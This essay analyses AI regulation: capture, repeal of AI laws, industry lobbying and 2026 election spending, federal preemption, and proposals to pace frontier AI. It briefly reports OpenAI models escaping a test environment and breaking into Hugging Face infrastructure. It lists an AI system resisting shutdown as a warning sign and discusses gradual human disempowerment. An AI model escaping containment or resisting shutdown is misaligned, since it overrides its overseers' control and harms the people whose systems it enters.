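But Transformer's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* reports, from unnamed sources, that Hochul's proposed rewrite went further than Tech:NYC, the local technology lobby, had sought, and that the group preferred some of the original wording. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's own explanation, that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". This makes it harder to show that the rewrite was capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, which requires evidence that industry plausibly caused much of the shift.

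Colorado's replacement also had support well beyond industry. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) lists the American Civil Liberties Union's state branch, a disability coalition and the Colorado Technology Association as testifying in favour. The state's chamber of commerce, a union and Consumer Reports asked for amendments, and no listed witness opposed the bill outright. The civil liberties and disability groups may have liked the bill less than their testimony suggests. By then a court had blocked the 2024 act and the attorney general had said he would not enforce it that summer, so they may have preferred a narrow law to one that might never take effect.

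In Europe, the missing standards gave legislators a reason to postpone the duties whether or not companies lobbied for the delay. Members of the European Parliament disagreed about the motive. According to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*, the Greens and the Left complained that the EU had "yielded to blackmail", while four groups, ranging from liberals to the far right, thought the simplification did not go far enough. The American executive order required so little of companies that the change of president is enough to explain its repeal.

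So industry was not the only force behind these changes, and perhaps not the main one in every case. Separating the two readings would require a case where a government repealed a rule that large AI companies liked, over their objection, and none of these four qualifies. Four cases are too few to show that such repeals never happen, and AI law is so new that there may not yet be many rules that incumbents would fight to keep.

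Governments imposed some new duties despite resistance, such as New York's 72-hour deadline, which survived a campaign against the whole bill. This is evidence that AI companies can lose a political fight, but a repeal would be stronger evidence, because a legislature can add a duty without taking away an advantage that companies already have.

California may soon provide a better test. Legislators weakened SB 53 at the request of AI developers before it passed, according to Route Fifty. One of the RAISE Act's sponsors said that some in the industry then tried to treat SB 53 as the upper limit for safety law. Under SB 53, a developer must report losing control of a model only if someone dies or is injured. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates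 AI Incident Reporting* argues that SB 53 will often fail to cover such incidents.

California's Executive Order N-9-26 has since directed state officials to recommend amendments, including a broader definition of the incidents that developers must report. This resembles the process Carpenter and Lewis described, in which politicians act on rare and conspicuous bad news. If legislators adopt the broader definition against developers' wishes, they will have corrected a rule that industry helped to weaken. But the amendments are not yet law, and developers might not resist them. OpenAI has called for common global standards for incident reporting.

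### What the record adds to the estimate

The four changes are not independent. Trump revoked the federal order, and his administration has challenged state AI laws, which added to the pressure on Colorado. New York took much of its text from California. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) connects Colorado's retreat with the worry about overregulation that also lay behind the European delay. A different American election result in 2024, or a serious AI accident a year earlier, might have changed several of these outcomes at once. The record also covers only about three years, which is too short to test a claim about what happens over forty.

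It therefore seems best to leave the range for captured rules at 0.2% to 2.5% a year and to assume a much higher rate for AI rules that large companies dislike, especially before those rules take effect. Four selected cases aren't enough to estimate that higher rate.

This weakens part of the case against early rules and part of the case for them. If Congress adopted a licence that proved clumsy and expensive for the leading developers, they would probably get it changed within a few years, so Dickinson and Frazier's concern about badly designed statutes may be less serious for AI than for other subjects. But developers who oppose a useful licence may also persuade legislators to postpone or narrow it before it has protected anyone.

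## Estimating whether delay would let safeguards be blocked for good

When opponents weaken an AI rule, its supporters can usually try again. Delay becomes a much more serious mistake if companies or officials strengthened by AI could eventually block every further attempt. Nobody can measure the likelihood of that as Freitas-Groff and Lewis measured how long policies and agencies last, because there are no past cases of AI-empowered actors gaining that much control. An estimate can instead draw on a theory of how an industry could outgrow its regulators, an argument about how the result could become permanent, and evidence from one American election year in which AI companies and investors spent heavily.

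### A race between learning and power

Regulating an old and stable technology is easy in principle, according to Callander, who teaches at Stanford's business school, because the government can pass the best rule before the industry is strong enough to resist it. But nobody yet knows the best rule for AI. Laboratory tests can reveal some harms, but a government learns how a technology affects society mostly by watching people use it, so it has to let the industry grow in order to learn. As the industry grows, it also becomes an interest group that can use its political power to stop the government from acting on what it has learned.

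The economist Joshua Gans had earlier studied two separate cases, one in which a society can reverse its adoption of AI and one in which it can't. In Callander's version, the society can reverse adoption at first but gradually loses that ability.

How fast this happens depends on how well the industry can deliver votes, and Callander names four things that matter:

- numbers, meaning how many voters work in the industry or in the businesses connected to it;
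- message, meaning how sympathetic the public is;
- money;
- location, meaning whether those voters live where the electoral system makes their votes count.

A developer's political power to block safeguards does not grow in proportion to its market power. A developer worth a trillion dollars might have only a few thousand employees, most of them in a state that one party always wins. The same company would be much harder to defeat if it supported jobs in every closely fought district.

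Callander does not estimate how large the industry would have to be before it could stop a licence, or when it might reach that size. His argument also shows only that a safeguard may come too late, not that it would be blocked for good. An industry that wins every vote this decade could still lose public sympathy or split into rival camps in the next.

If the legislature's learning and the industry's political power both depend only on the industry's size, slowing growth gives the legislature more years but does not change whether it learns enough to act before the industry can block safeguards. The legislature would do better to learn more from each stage of growth. That may be difficult, because companies often know more about the harms than the government does. Callander and Li found that a government has trouble getting this information from firms that hope to profit from AI, and that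 competition makes it harder. A legislature could therefore learn little even if it let the industry grow for three years.

### Demands for more evidence

A company that expects to gain power has a reason to ask for more time. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that industries have often used demands for better evidence to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 Fred Singer, who opposed action on climate change, called its scientific basis "too uncertain to justify drastic action". The paper compares these statements with a very similar passage in a 2024 letter from members of Congress, who opposed the Californian AI safety bill SB 1047 partly because they thought current evidence did not justify it.

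Similar wording does not make the AI argument wrong. By 1965 the evidence against smoking was already strong, since the US Surgeon General had concluded a year earlier that it caused lung cancer. In 2024 nobody could point to mass casualties caused by an AI model. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued that probabilities of catastrophe from advanced AI mean little because no past data exist to check them against. Bommasani and sixteen co-authors asked for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal policy", a description that fits a licence. Casper and colleagues point out that five of those seventeen had company ties that the article did not disclose, which is a reason to read the argument carefully but does not refute it.

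Companies are also partly responsible for the poor state of the evidence. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, and Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. For this reason, Casper and his co-authors treat ignorance about AI as a reason to regulate how developers work, for instance by requiring them to document and disclose, even where it is too early to limit what they may build. This seems right, and it narrows the disagreement. Weak evidence is a good objection to a licence that lets a regulator refuse a model, but a poor one to a duty to report incidents, because the reports would supply the missing evidence.

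### Lobbying and dependence

People who warn that the chance to regulate AI is disappearing may mean that lobbying will make safeguards harder to pass, that society will become too dependent on AI to give it up, or that people will lose all power to correct their institutions.

Lobbying is the most familiar of these. In *Silicon Valley Found a Cure for Accountability. It Takes Six Months* (Tomorrow's Mess), Casey Mock recalls that when he lobbied for Amazon, his surest way to stop a bill was to slow the legislature until it ran out of time. State legislatures are especially vulnerable because many finish work by early June and have to pass a budget first. But a bill stopped this way can come back the next year, and lobbying lowers a safeguard's yearly chance of passing without reducing it to zero.

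Mock also makes the claim about dependence, accusing the industry of trying to delay rules until its products are "too embedded to restrain". He cites David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser at the time, as an example of the argument companies would then use. In November 2025, Sacks said that half of the country's economic growth came from AI investment and warned that pulling back could cause a recession.

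Dependence on AI would rule out some safeguards. If hospitals and banks ran on AI, no legislature would order them to switch it off for a year. But countries depend just as heavily on electricity, aircraft and banks, and they regulate all three. A licence for new models would leave existing ones running, so a society that depended on AI could still require one. Dependence threatens bans and pauses more than licensing, and it mostly gives companies more bargaining power over the terms.

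### Losing the means of correction

Lobbying and dependence don't make delay permanent as long as voters can replace a government and the government can enforce its laws. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose that ability even if no company or AI system tried to take it from them.

Kulveit and his co-authors argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems need people because until now only people could do most of the work and thinking. They say the second reason is easy to overlook because every society so far has needed people. If AI did most work better and more cheaply, that need would disappear and deliberate steering would weaken too. Workers could not strike effectively if a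 company could replace them, and consumers without wages would have little to spend.

A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a strong interest in keeping them productive and reasonably content. If its revenue came mainly from taxes on AI profits, it would have little incentive to make sure they were represented. AI could also give the state much more influence over culture and behaviour, making it harder for citizens to organise. A legislature that wanted to license AI developers would then depend on taxes from the companies it was trying to restrain, and voters who supported licensing would have little to bargain with.

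Companies that profit from replacing workers could spend some of those profits on shaping policy and public opinion. This would help them replace more workers and make it harder for people to protect their economic position through politics. Institutions that might have corrected one another would all be under the same pressure.

Kulveit and colleagues call the resulting loss of influence "effectively irreversible". Governments have seized property and committed genocide before, but they still relied on people, and systems that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. A state that no longer relied on people would not face that limit. The paper gives no probability or date for this outcome.

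In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that such scenarios leave out meaningful resistance. He argues that Kulveit and his co-authors let technology advance under its own momentum while society slides towards catastrophe and every feedback makes the problem worse. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door and people deciding whether to walk through it. Jedlička expects people to react to the prospect of losing control well before they have lost it, through political movements and perhaps serious conflict, so that society's path branches or reverses.

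Kulveit and his co-authors ask whether people would notice and stop the process, and answer that pressures in the economy, culture and politics reinforce one another. This explains why resistance would be difficult, but not why it would fail. Countries that live on oil revenue provide a rough test of their point about taxes. Many are autocracies, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one, so strong institutions can survive the change in incentives for at least some decades.

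However, oil states still need soldiers, police and civil servants, and Jedlička's historical examples also come from societies that needed people's labour. His objection is therefore strongest early on, while people still have leverage, and weaker if AI has already replaced most of them. This is mildly reassuring for a legislature deciding now. It also makes lobbying more important than it first seems. A lobby can't block a licence for good by winning one vote, but if it keeps winning for fifteen years, the country may still have no licence when people lose their leverage.

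### What AI money bought in 2026

The US midterm elections of November 2026 were the first general elections in which AI companies and their investors spent heavily. Much of the money went through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its main donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts spending by AI committees at $79 million across 68 seats in Congress.

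*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) counted $27.9 million from committees that want light AI rules and $44.4 million from committees that want stricter ones, based on federal filings up to November 6. Some committees in the second group draw on teachers' unions and Democratic donors as well as people in the industry. A year earlier, Senator Thom Tillis had told Quartz (2025) that AI was "sort of operating as one". By Callander's reasoning, a divided industry should find it harder to overwhelm a legislature.

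The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, where Alex Bores, who co-authored the RAISE Act, was running. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to Stan. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the total slightly lower, at $21.3 million, out of $50.7 million that the two networks spent on all primaries. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the nomination still went to someone who wanted safeguards. The result is also weak evidence that Leading the Future's money decided the race, because its rivals outspent it.

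Bores had worried more about the effect on other politicians. Before the vote, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reported his warning that the spending would deter legislators elsewhere from trying to regulate AI. Election results can't show whether he was right, because nobody can count the bills that legislators decided not to write.

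By Gage's count, Leading the Future entered three competitive races in the general election and lost them all. The largest was for a Senate seat in South Carolina, where it spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". The Democrats Public First backed won, and most of the Republicans it backed lost. Party therefore seems to explain these results better than AI policy does. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that wave. Local votes on data centres were less tied to party, and the industry lost 40 of 41.

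The cryptocurrency industry had seemed much stronger two years before. Cooper, a critic of both industries writing in *The American Prospect*, reports that the crypto industry spent $245 million in 2024, more than any other corporate interest. Its main super PAC, Fairshake, took credit for the defeat of Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. In 2025 Congress passed a law on stablecoins, which are digital tokens pegged to the dollar, and crypto companies counted it as their biggest victory. Leading the Future copied Fairshake's approach and shares a spokesman with it, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*.

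In 2026 crypto groups spent $64 million to keep Brown from returning to the Senate, and he won anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that Fairshake's claimed success rate of about 92% came largely from backing candidates who were going to win. It backed the winner in all 74 races with a clear or likely favourite, but in only 10 of 18 competitive ones. White thinks much of its influence came from legislators' fear of it, which has now diminished. The group went from feared to beaten in just two years, which counts against the idea that political power gained through money only grows. But the stablecoin law remains in force after its supporters' election loss, so an industry may need power only briefly to get a lasting result.

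AI companies may also have more influence than election results show. Voters were paying attention to data centres in November 2026, but fewer people follow committee work. Technology and AI companies spent $50 million on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2025, Quartz reports, though some of that presumably concerned other subjects. Governor Hochul weakened the RAISE Act in private negotiations months before Bores's primary. Leading the Future still has more than $20 million and says it is preparing for 2028.

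### Strong support, but no law yet

The public supports AI regulation. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI and 74% said they did not trust the leaders of AI companies. Of Callander's four sources of power, the industry most clearly lacks a sympathetic message.

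Polls may still be a poor guide to legislation. Callander follows the economist Mancur Olson, who advised anyone predicting a political outcome to look at the interest groups on each side rather than at public opinion. Stigler also pointed out that elections cover every issue at once. In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #85* that more of them said so of other issues, such as the cost of living.

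In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Callander counts an industry's workforce among its sources of votes. Although the employees did not ask for a licence, their letter suggests that AI companies cannot rely on all of those votes.

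Congress has also moved towards stronger rules. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that the original FRONTIER Act, in July 2026, sought uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state laws. By December, Hashim and colleagues found that neither the revised bill nor its two rivals, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act would also let a government testing centre limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. Legislators introduced the strongest federal bills so far a month after the midterms, although Mock had warned in 2025 that the industry hoped to stall until the midterms, by which time it would be too late for meaningful action.

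None of the three is law, however, and only the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, has a Republican sponsor. Introducing a bill takes a legislator little effort, and most bills go no further. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control Congress, but a Republican president can veto what they pass, and a minority in the Senate can hold it up. These are ordinary obstacles, and the next elections could remove some of them. The evidence from 2026 suggests much more strongly that safeguards are hard to pass than that they have become impossible to pass.

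### The chance of losing the option during a three-year wait

For a legislature deciding whether to wait three years, the blocking point matters only if it falls within those three years. If it comes later, the legislature can still act when the wait ends, and if it has already passed, acting now would not help. If there is a 20% chance of reaching the blocking point in the next twenty years, spread evenly over the period, the chance that it falls within the three-year wait is 3%. If the same 20% were spread evenly over the next six years, the chance would be 10%.

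The delay may also last longer than anyone intended, because people turn to other issues and narrowly rejected policies often stay rejected for decades. If a three-year delay became a ten-year one, the 3% in the first example would rise to 10%.

The 20% is only an illustration, since neither Callander nor Kulveit and his co-authors offer a figure. The 2026 elections are a reason to think that campaign money alone will not block safeguards for good within three years. They are much weaker evidence on whether the loss of human labour and influence could do so, which depends mainly on how quickly AI replaces people. For a three-year wait, a range of 1% to 10% seems defensible. This is a judgement based on much less evidence than the range for the reform rate, and someone who expects AI to take over most human work within a few years could reasonably go higher.

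### Signs that the blocking point is getting closer

Some signs would show that the industry's lobbying power was growing. A later election could still reverse these:

- Committees that oppose safeguards start winning competitive races, in years that favour either party.
- The industry's rival networks stop opposing each other and fund the same candidates.
- Legislators who supported a licence drop it although the evidence of harm has not weakened.
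- AI jobs and investment spread through closely fought districts, and towns that now vote against data centres begin to defend them.
- Safeguards that about nine in ten people want keep failing in Congress after Congress, whichever party is in control.
- Congress forbids states to pass stronger AI laws without adopting strong rules of its own.

Other signs would show that people were losing the means of correction. These are more serious, because by the time they are obvious there may be little left to reverse them with:

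- Courts, tax offices or armed forces can no longer work without AI systems that they do not control and cannot replace.
- Governments draw a growing share of their revenue from AI profits and a shrinking share from wages. Labour's share of US GDP stayed at around 60% for over a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues, so a large and lasting fall would be a warning.
- Leaders use AI for work that once needed thousands of officials, police or soldiers, so that those people can no longer stop an unlawful order by refusing to carry it out.
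- Governments lose court cases or elections over AI and carry on as before.
- An AI system keeps running after its operators and the authorities have tried to shut it down.

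## Checking whether a captured rule would itself keep out stronger safeguards

A legislature could make both mistakes with one vote, although the estimates so far treat them as alternatives. If developers captured an AI licensing rule and then used it to block stronger safeguards, the country would have a bad rule and no working safeguard.

A fair comparison therefore has to include the effect of an early rule on later ones. Suppose a strong safeguard has a 40% chance of passing in the next ten years if the legislature does nothing now. If a captured licence cut that chance to 25%, the expected harm would include 15% of the strong safeguard's value, in addition to the licence's direct harm. If the licence raised the chance to 50%, even a captured one would have a benefit to weigh against its harms. These figures are invented. Nobody has measured the effect, and there is dispute even over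 whether an early rule makes stronger safeguards more or less likely.

### How a captured rule could block a better one

A captured licence makes the licensed companies richer, so they can spend more on lobbying. It may also unite them. Rival AI companies and investors backed opposing sides in the 2026 elections, but if a licence left only three developers in the market, those three might want the same things from Congress.

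The licence could also satisfy public demand for action. A legislator who voted for a weak one could tell voters that AI companies now need a licence, and few voters would check what the tests required.

Finally, the statute that created the licence could override stricter state laws. Richer companies and a satisfied public make a stronger law harder to pass, but an override stops a state from enforcing one even if its legislature passes it unanimously.

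An early rule can also make later safeguards easier. A licensing agency would acquire legal powers that a later government could use differently, hire people who can test models, and keep records of the results. Callander recommends creating a dedicated AI agency early, partly to reduce the risk of capture. He asks how different American finance would look if the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had existed before the industry's malpractice in the 2000s. Even a badly captured agency can leave something useful to its successors, as the offshore drilling regulator did for the three agencies that replaced it.

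### What AI policy experts feared

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) found that AI policy experts worried more about companies getting weak rules than about large companies getting strict rules that keep out small ones. The second kind of capture, described by Stigler, is often what people have in mind when they warn about capture.

Kevin Wei conducted 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each in January and February 2024. One was with a group, so he spoke to more than 17 people. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and researchers at American and European think tanks. The team did not contact anyone who was then affiliated with a company that develops general-purpose AI. Wei showed them a table of ways companies influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. Two of his co-authors then classified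 the answers independently.

| Channel of influence | What companies do | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby at meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund researchers and give them access to computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold information about their models or release only what helps them | 9 |
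| Status | Benefit from policymakers' deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Pay for sponsored content and host events with news outlets | 7 |

Most interviewees feared that capture would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted that it mattered. One said that developers were not trying to protect a market because they had not yet turned their products into successful businesses. That reason no longer holds. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. The other skeptic said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars, which is still a reasonable point about the most advanced models.

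The counts measure how often experts raised each channel, not how much influence companies gained through it. The sample was small and not random, and the table may have prompted some answers. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

Still, the interviews suggest that both acting and waiting can lead to capture and to blocked safeguards. If companies persuade a legislature to adopt nothing, their influence has blocked a safeguard. A legislature that waits three years also gives companies three more years to set the agenda. If it does act, the experts' fears suggest that it should worry at least as much about a licence with easy tests as about one that only the largest developers can pass.

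### Standards that fit the first companies' technology

A captured rule could also limit which safeguards are technically possible. In Callander's account, the first companies in a market are also the first to gain political power. If a newcomer with a different technology threatens to overtake them, these companies can lobby for standards that favour their own approach. Newcomers anticipate this, so they stay close to the established technology and try to outdo the leaders with it. The industry then keeps whatever approach it tried first, and nobody finds out whether another would have worked better.

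Economists already knew of other ways a technology can become locked in. For instance, a company that has made the same product for years gets better at making it. Callander sees no such benefit when politics causes the lock-in.

Suppose the AI licence required tests designed for today's chatbots. A start-up with a design whose reasoning was much easier to inspect would struggle to get a licence if the tests did not fit, and investors would prefer companies that copied the leaders. Ten years later, a legislature that wanted to require inspectable models might find that nobody knew how to build a competitive one. Callander offers a theory and does not show that this has happened in AI. The risk is also smaller if a standard specifies a result, such as refusing to help make a biological weapon, and lets developers choose the method.

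### Federal preemption of state AI laws

The clearest way for a weak rule to keep out a stronger one is *preemption*, in which a higher level of government overrides the laws of a lower one. A federal law can set a floor, which every state must meet and any state may exceed, or a ceiling, which no state may exceed. If the federal rule is weak, a floor leaves stricter state laws in force, but a ceiling overrides them, so developers have to meet only the federal rule.

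A ceiling also reduces the number of legislatures that could adopt a stronger safeguard. Suppose each of ten states has a 5% chance of adopting one in a given year. If those chances were independent, the probability that at least one state would succeed is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Under a ceiling, only Congress could act, and its chance might be 5%. The real difference is probably smaller because the same events affect many states at once. But states copy each other, as New York did with California's law, so one success can spread.

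The first federal attempt at a ceiling on state AI rules included no federal rule to replace them. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, which the Senate removed by 99 votes to 1. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that Republican lawmakers were circulating similar language by November. President Trump then signed an executive order to curtail state AI laws. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that states run by both parties kept legislating anyway.

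An executive order can direct federal agencies to oppose a state law, but it can't repeal one. The privacy group EPIC argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, and has contested every federal move towards preemption since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Federal pressure can still influence states, and Colorado faced it, among other pressures, before replacing its AI act.

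In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a narrower override. Their draft would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026) and written some existing federal programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). A safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

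Large technology companies evidently value preemption. That same month, in R Street Institute's *AI Preemption in Exchange for Unconstitutional Online Safety Bills*, Josh Withrow and Adam Thierer discussed press reports that the White House was considering giving the companies some preemption if they supported a package of online safety bills. Withrow and Thierer urged the companies to refuse.

AI developers have proposed very different versions of preemption. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), the preemption section of OpenAI's framework was far more developed than the sections on how to measure risk, where to set thresholds and who would assess the models. A law written that way could immediately stop states from regulating and leave the protection for later. Anthropic wrote in its *Policy on the AI Exponential* that preemption should be "surgical" and leave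 states free to regulate matters such as child safety. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted existing state rules to stay unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as the company's proposal.

As of December 2026, Congress has not passed a general override of state AI laws, and its members have moved towards a federal floor, a minimum standard that states can exceed. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, released in November, sets such a floor, and neither of the two main rival bills would displace stronger state laws. But the debate continues. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a Utah lawmaker, an industry representative and a privacy advocate presenting competing views at an event that month. A later Congress could also amend a law that sets a floor so that it limits how strict state rules can be.

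There are good arguments for a ceiling. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londono (2026) argues for a single preemptive statute because experience with other digital technologies showed that a patchwork of state laws is costly, confusing and self-defeating. Complying with many different laws is also a fixed cost that large developers can bear more easily than small ones, so a patchwork might itself protect incumbents. A ceiling can also stop a captured or clumsy state rule from spreading across the country the way California's furniture standard spread.

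These arguments support a ceiling only if the federal rule protects people at least as well as the state laws it displaces. At the reform rates estimated earlier, a weak federal rule would probably last more than ten years. An expiry date helps, but even a rule that expires after three years would last as long as the delay in the licensing example, and the companies could spend that time lobbying for an extension.

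### Amodei's plan to pace frontier AI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower progress in AI capabilities. In that essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he acknowledged that his company's support for regulation had led to accusations of regulatory capture. On November 30 he outlined possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Parekh and VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, describe what it would require of companies developing the most advanced, or frontier, models:

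- Developers would assess a model's risks when they began training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or third parties they licensed, would test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release or a training run.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's.
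- Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.
- A qualified agency would hold back any model that reached a set level of capability without matching safeguards.

Parekh thinks the powers over training come close to a licence to train. Amodei wants any federal law to be mainly a floor, and he does not want compliance to shield companies from lawsuits.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan regulatory capture. He wrote that its requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", but would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. If everyone had to comply, fixed costs would indeed weigh more on small developers. A cost of $50 million a year is 0.1% of revenue for a developer that earns $50 billion, and half the revenue of a start-up that earns $100 million. But Amodei's outline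 is for frontier models, and a start-up that adapts a small model might never come under it. The burden would fall mainly on companies trying to reach the frontier, which already need enormous sums for training.

VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about small models, particularly those that anyone can download and modify. Sacks's objection would be much stronger if legislators extended the plan to such models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on an approval regime. A developer would then pay for harm after it happened, which helps little if the harm is too large for any company to pay for.

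Dave Karpf, who has long written about technology executives' manifestos, objects for a different reason. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), a reply to the September essay, he accepts that AI needs regulation and that Amodei is sincere. But he objects that the industry would be designing its own oversight, through proposals that all benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise if they got in its way. He asks who would pay the evaluators working inside an AI company. If they earned a fifth as much as the employees beside them, they would eventually apply for jobs there. If the company's funders paid them well, they would not be independent. Karpf compares this to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed. Bank supervisors, by contrast, have legal authority.

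The November plan partly addresses his objection, because Amodei now wants Congress to make the requirements compulsory. A legal mandate would stop Anthropic from sending the evaluators away, but it would not by itself determine who paid them or where they worked next.

Neither critic has shown that the plan is captured. Carpenter and Moss's standard requires a shift in policy away from the public interest, and Congress has not enacted any of the plan. A company may also support a rule for several reasons, which its press releases would not reveal. Wei's interviewees suggested that some companies sincerely want safety, some hope to embarrass a competitor, and others want the law to require what they already do so that rivals have to pay for it too.

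Accusations of capture can also serve companies. Wei and his co-authors question whether some accusations from companies are sincere, and they cite research on Boston, where such accusations helped to legitimise deregulation of the ride-for-hire industry. Hashim and Sacks both said that Anthropic was serving itself, although in October Hashim thought its draft federal bill too weak and in November Sacks thought Amodei's plan too burdensome. Whom a rule serves can be judged only from its text and effects. Who proposed it is still a reason to read it closely, especially since Wei and colleagues report that many companies support regulation in public but are much less supportive in private.

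### Whether weak laws lead to stronger ones

People who want strong safeguards disagree about whether to support weak ones in the meantime. The blogger MichaelDickens (2026), in *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, wants a worldwide ban on superintelligent AI until someone can prove it safe, so he counts most current proposals as weak, but he thinks they could still help. A government can't enforce a ban without knowing who can build such systems, and weak laws could require that information. Published tests and protection for whistleblowers could reveal alarming behaviour early enough to change politicians' minds. Politicians who have voted for one AI law may also find the next one less extreme.

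But he worries that politicians will say they already have rules and need no more. Campaigners also have limited time, and working on a weak bill leaves them less of it for a strong one. He found no clear evidence on which effect is larger. Weak laws have sometimes come before strong ones, but growing public concern could have caused both. The most rigorous research he found was a 1983 review of the "foot-in-the-door" effect, the idea that people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a large one. Its results were mixed, and a legislature is not much like a person answering a request.

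California's SB 53 is an example of both effects. In New York, it served as the template for weakening the RAISE Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford reported that about a year after it passed, California officials proposed much stronger measures, including emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI laboratories. Anthropic's June framework also built on duties already in force in California and New York. The California proposals are not yet law, though, and recent AI incidents might have prompted them even without SB 53.

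The referendum evidence weakens the argument that passing a weak law reduces public demand for a strong one, because public attention also falls after a rejection. The argument about campaigners' time depends on whether a stronger bill is available. MichaelDickens points out that supporting SB 53 took nothing away from a stronger bill, because there was no competing one. Congress now has a stronger competing bill, and a weak one could use up the votes and attention it needs.

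On this evidence, a weak law probably helps a little if it allows stricter laws. A weak law that blocks stricter ones is much more dangerous, because its supporters would give up a legal power in return for a political effect that may not exist.

### Questions to ask about a particular rule

The most important thing to check is whether a rule displaces other rules. The bill's text shows which subjects it takes away from the states, for how long, and whether the override applies even if the federal agency never writes its standards. An override that takes effect only once a federal standard is in force is safer than one that starts when the president signs the bill.

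It also matters whether the rule creates expertise that the companies do not control. An agency with its own staff and budget and the power to demand records could enforce a stronger law later, while one that relies on the developers' tests would have to take their word for what a stronger law should require. Amodei's embedded evaluators might or might not be independent of the companies, depending on who paid them.

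The hardest question is whether the rule would still protect anyone if companies captured it. A captured licensing rule might protect nobody, because the regulator could approve the leading developers' models with little testing and refuse a newcomer's. A duty to publish test results and report incidents would keep more of its value, since courts, journalists and state legislators could use the information even if the federal regulator ignored it. Companies can still choose tests that their models are likely to do well on, so someone independent has to check the tests.

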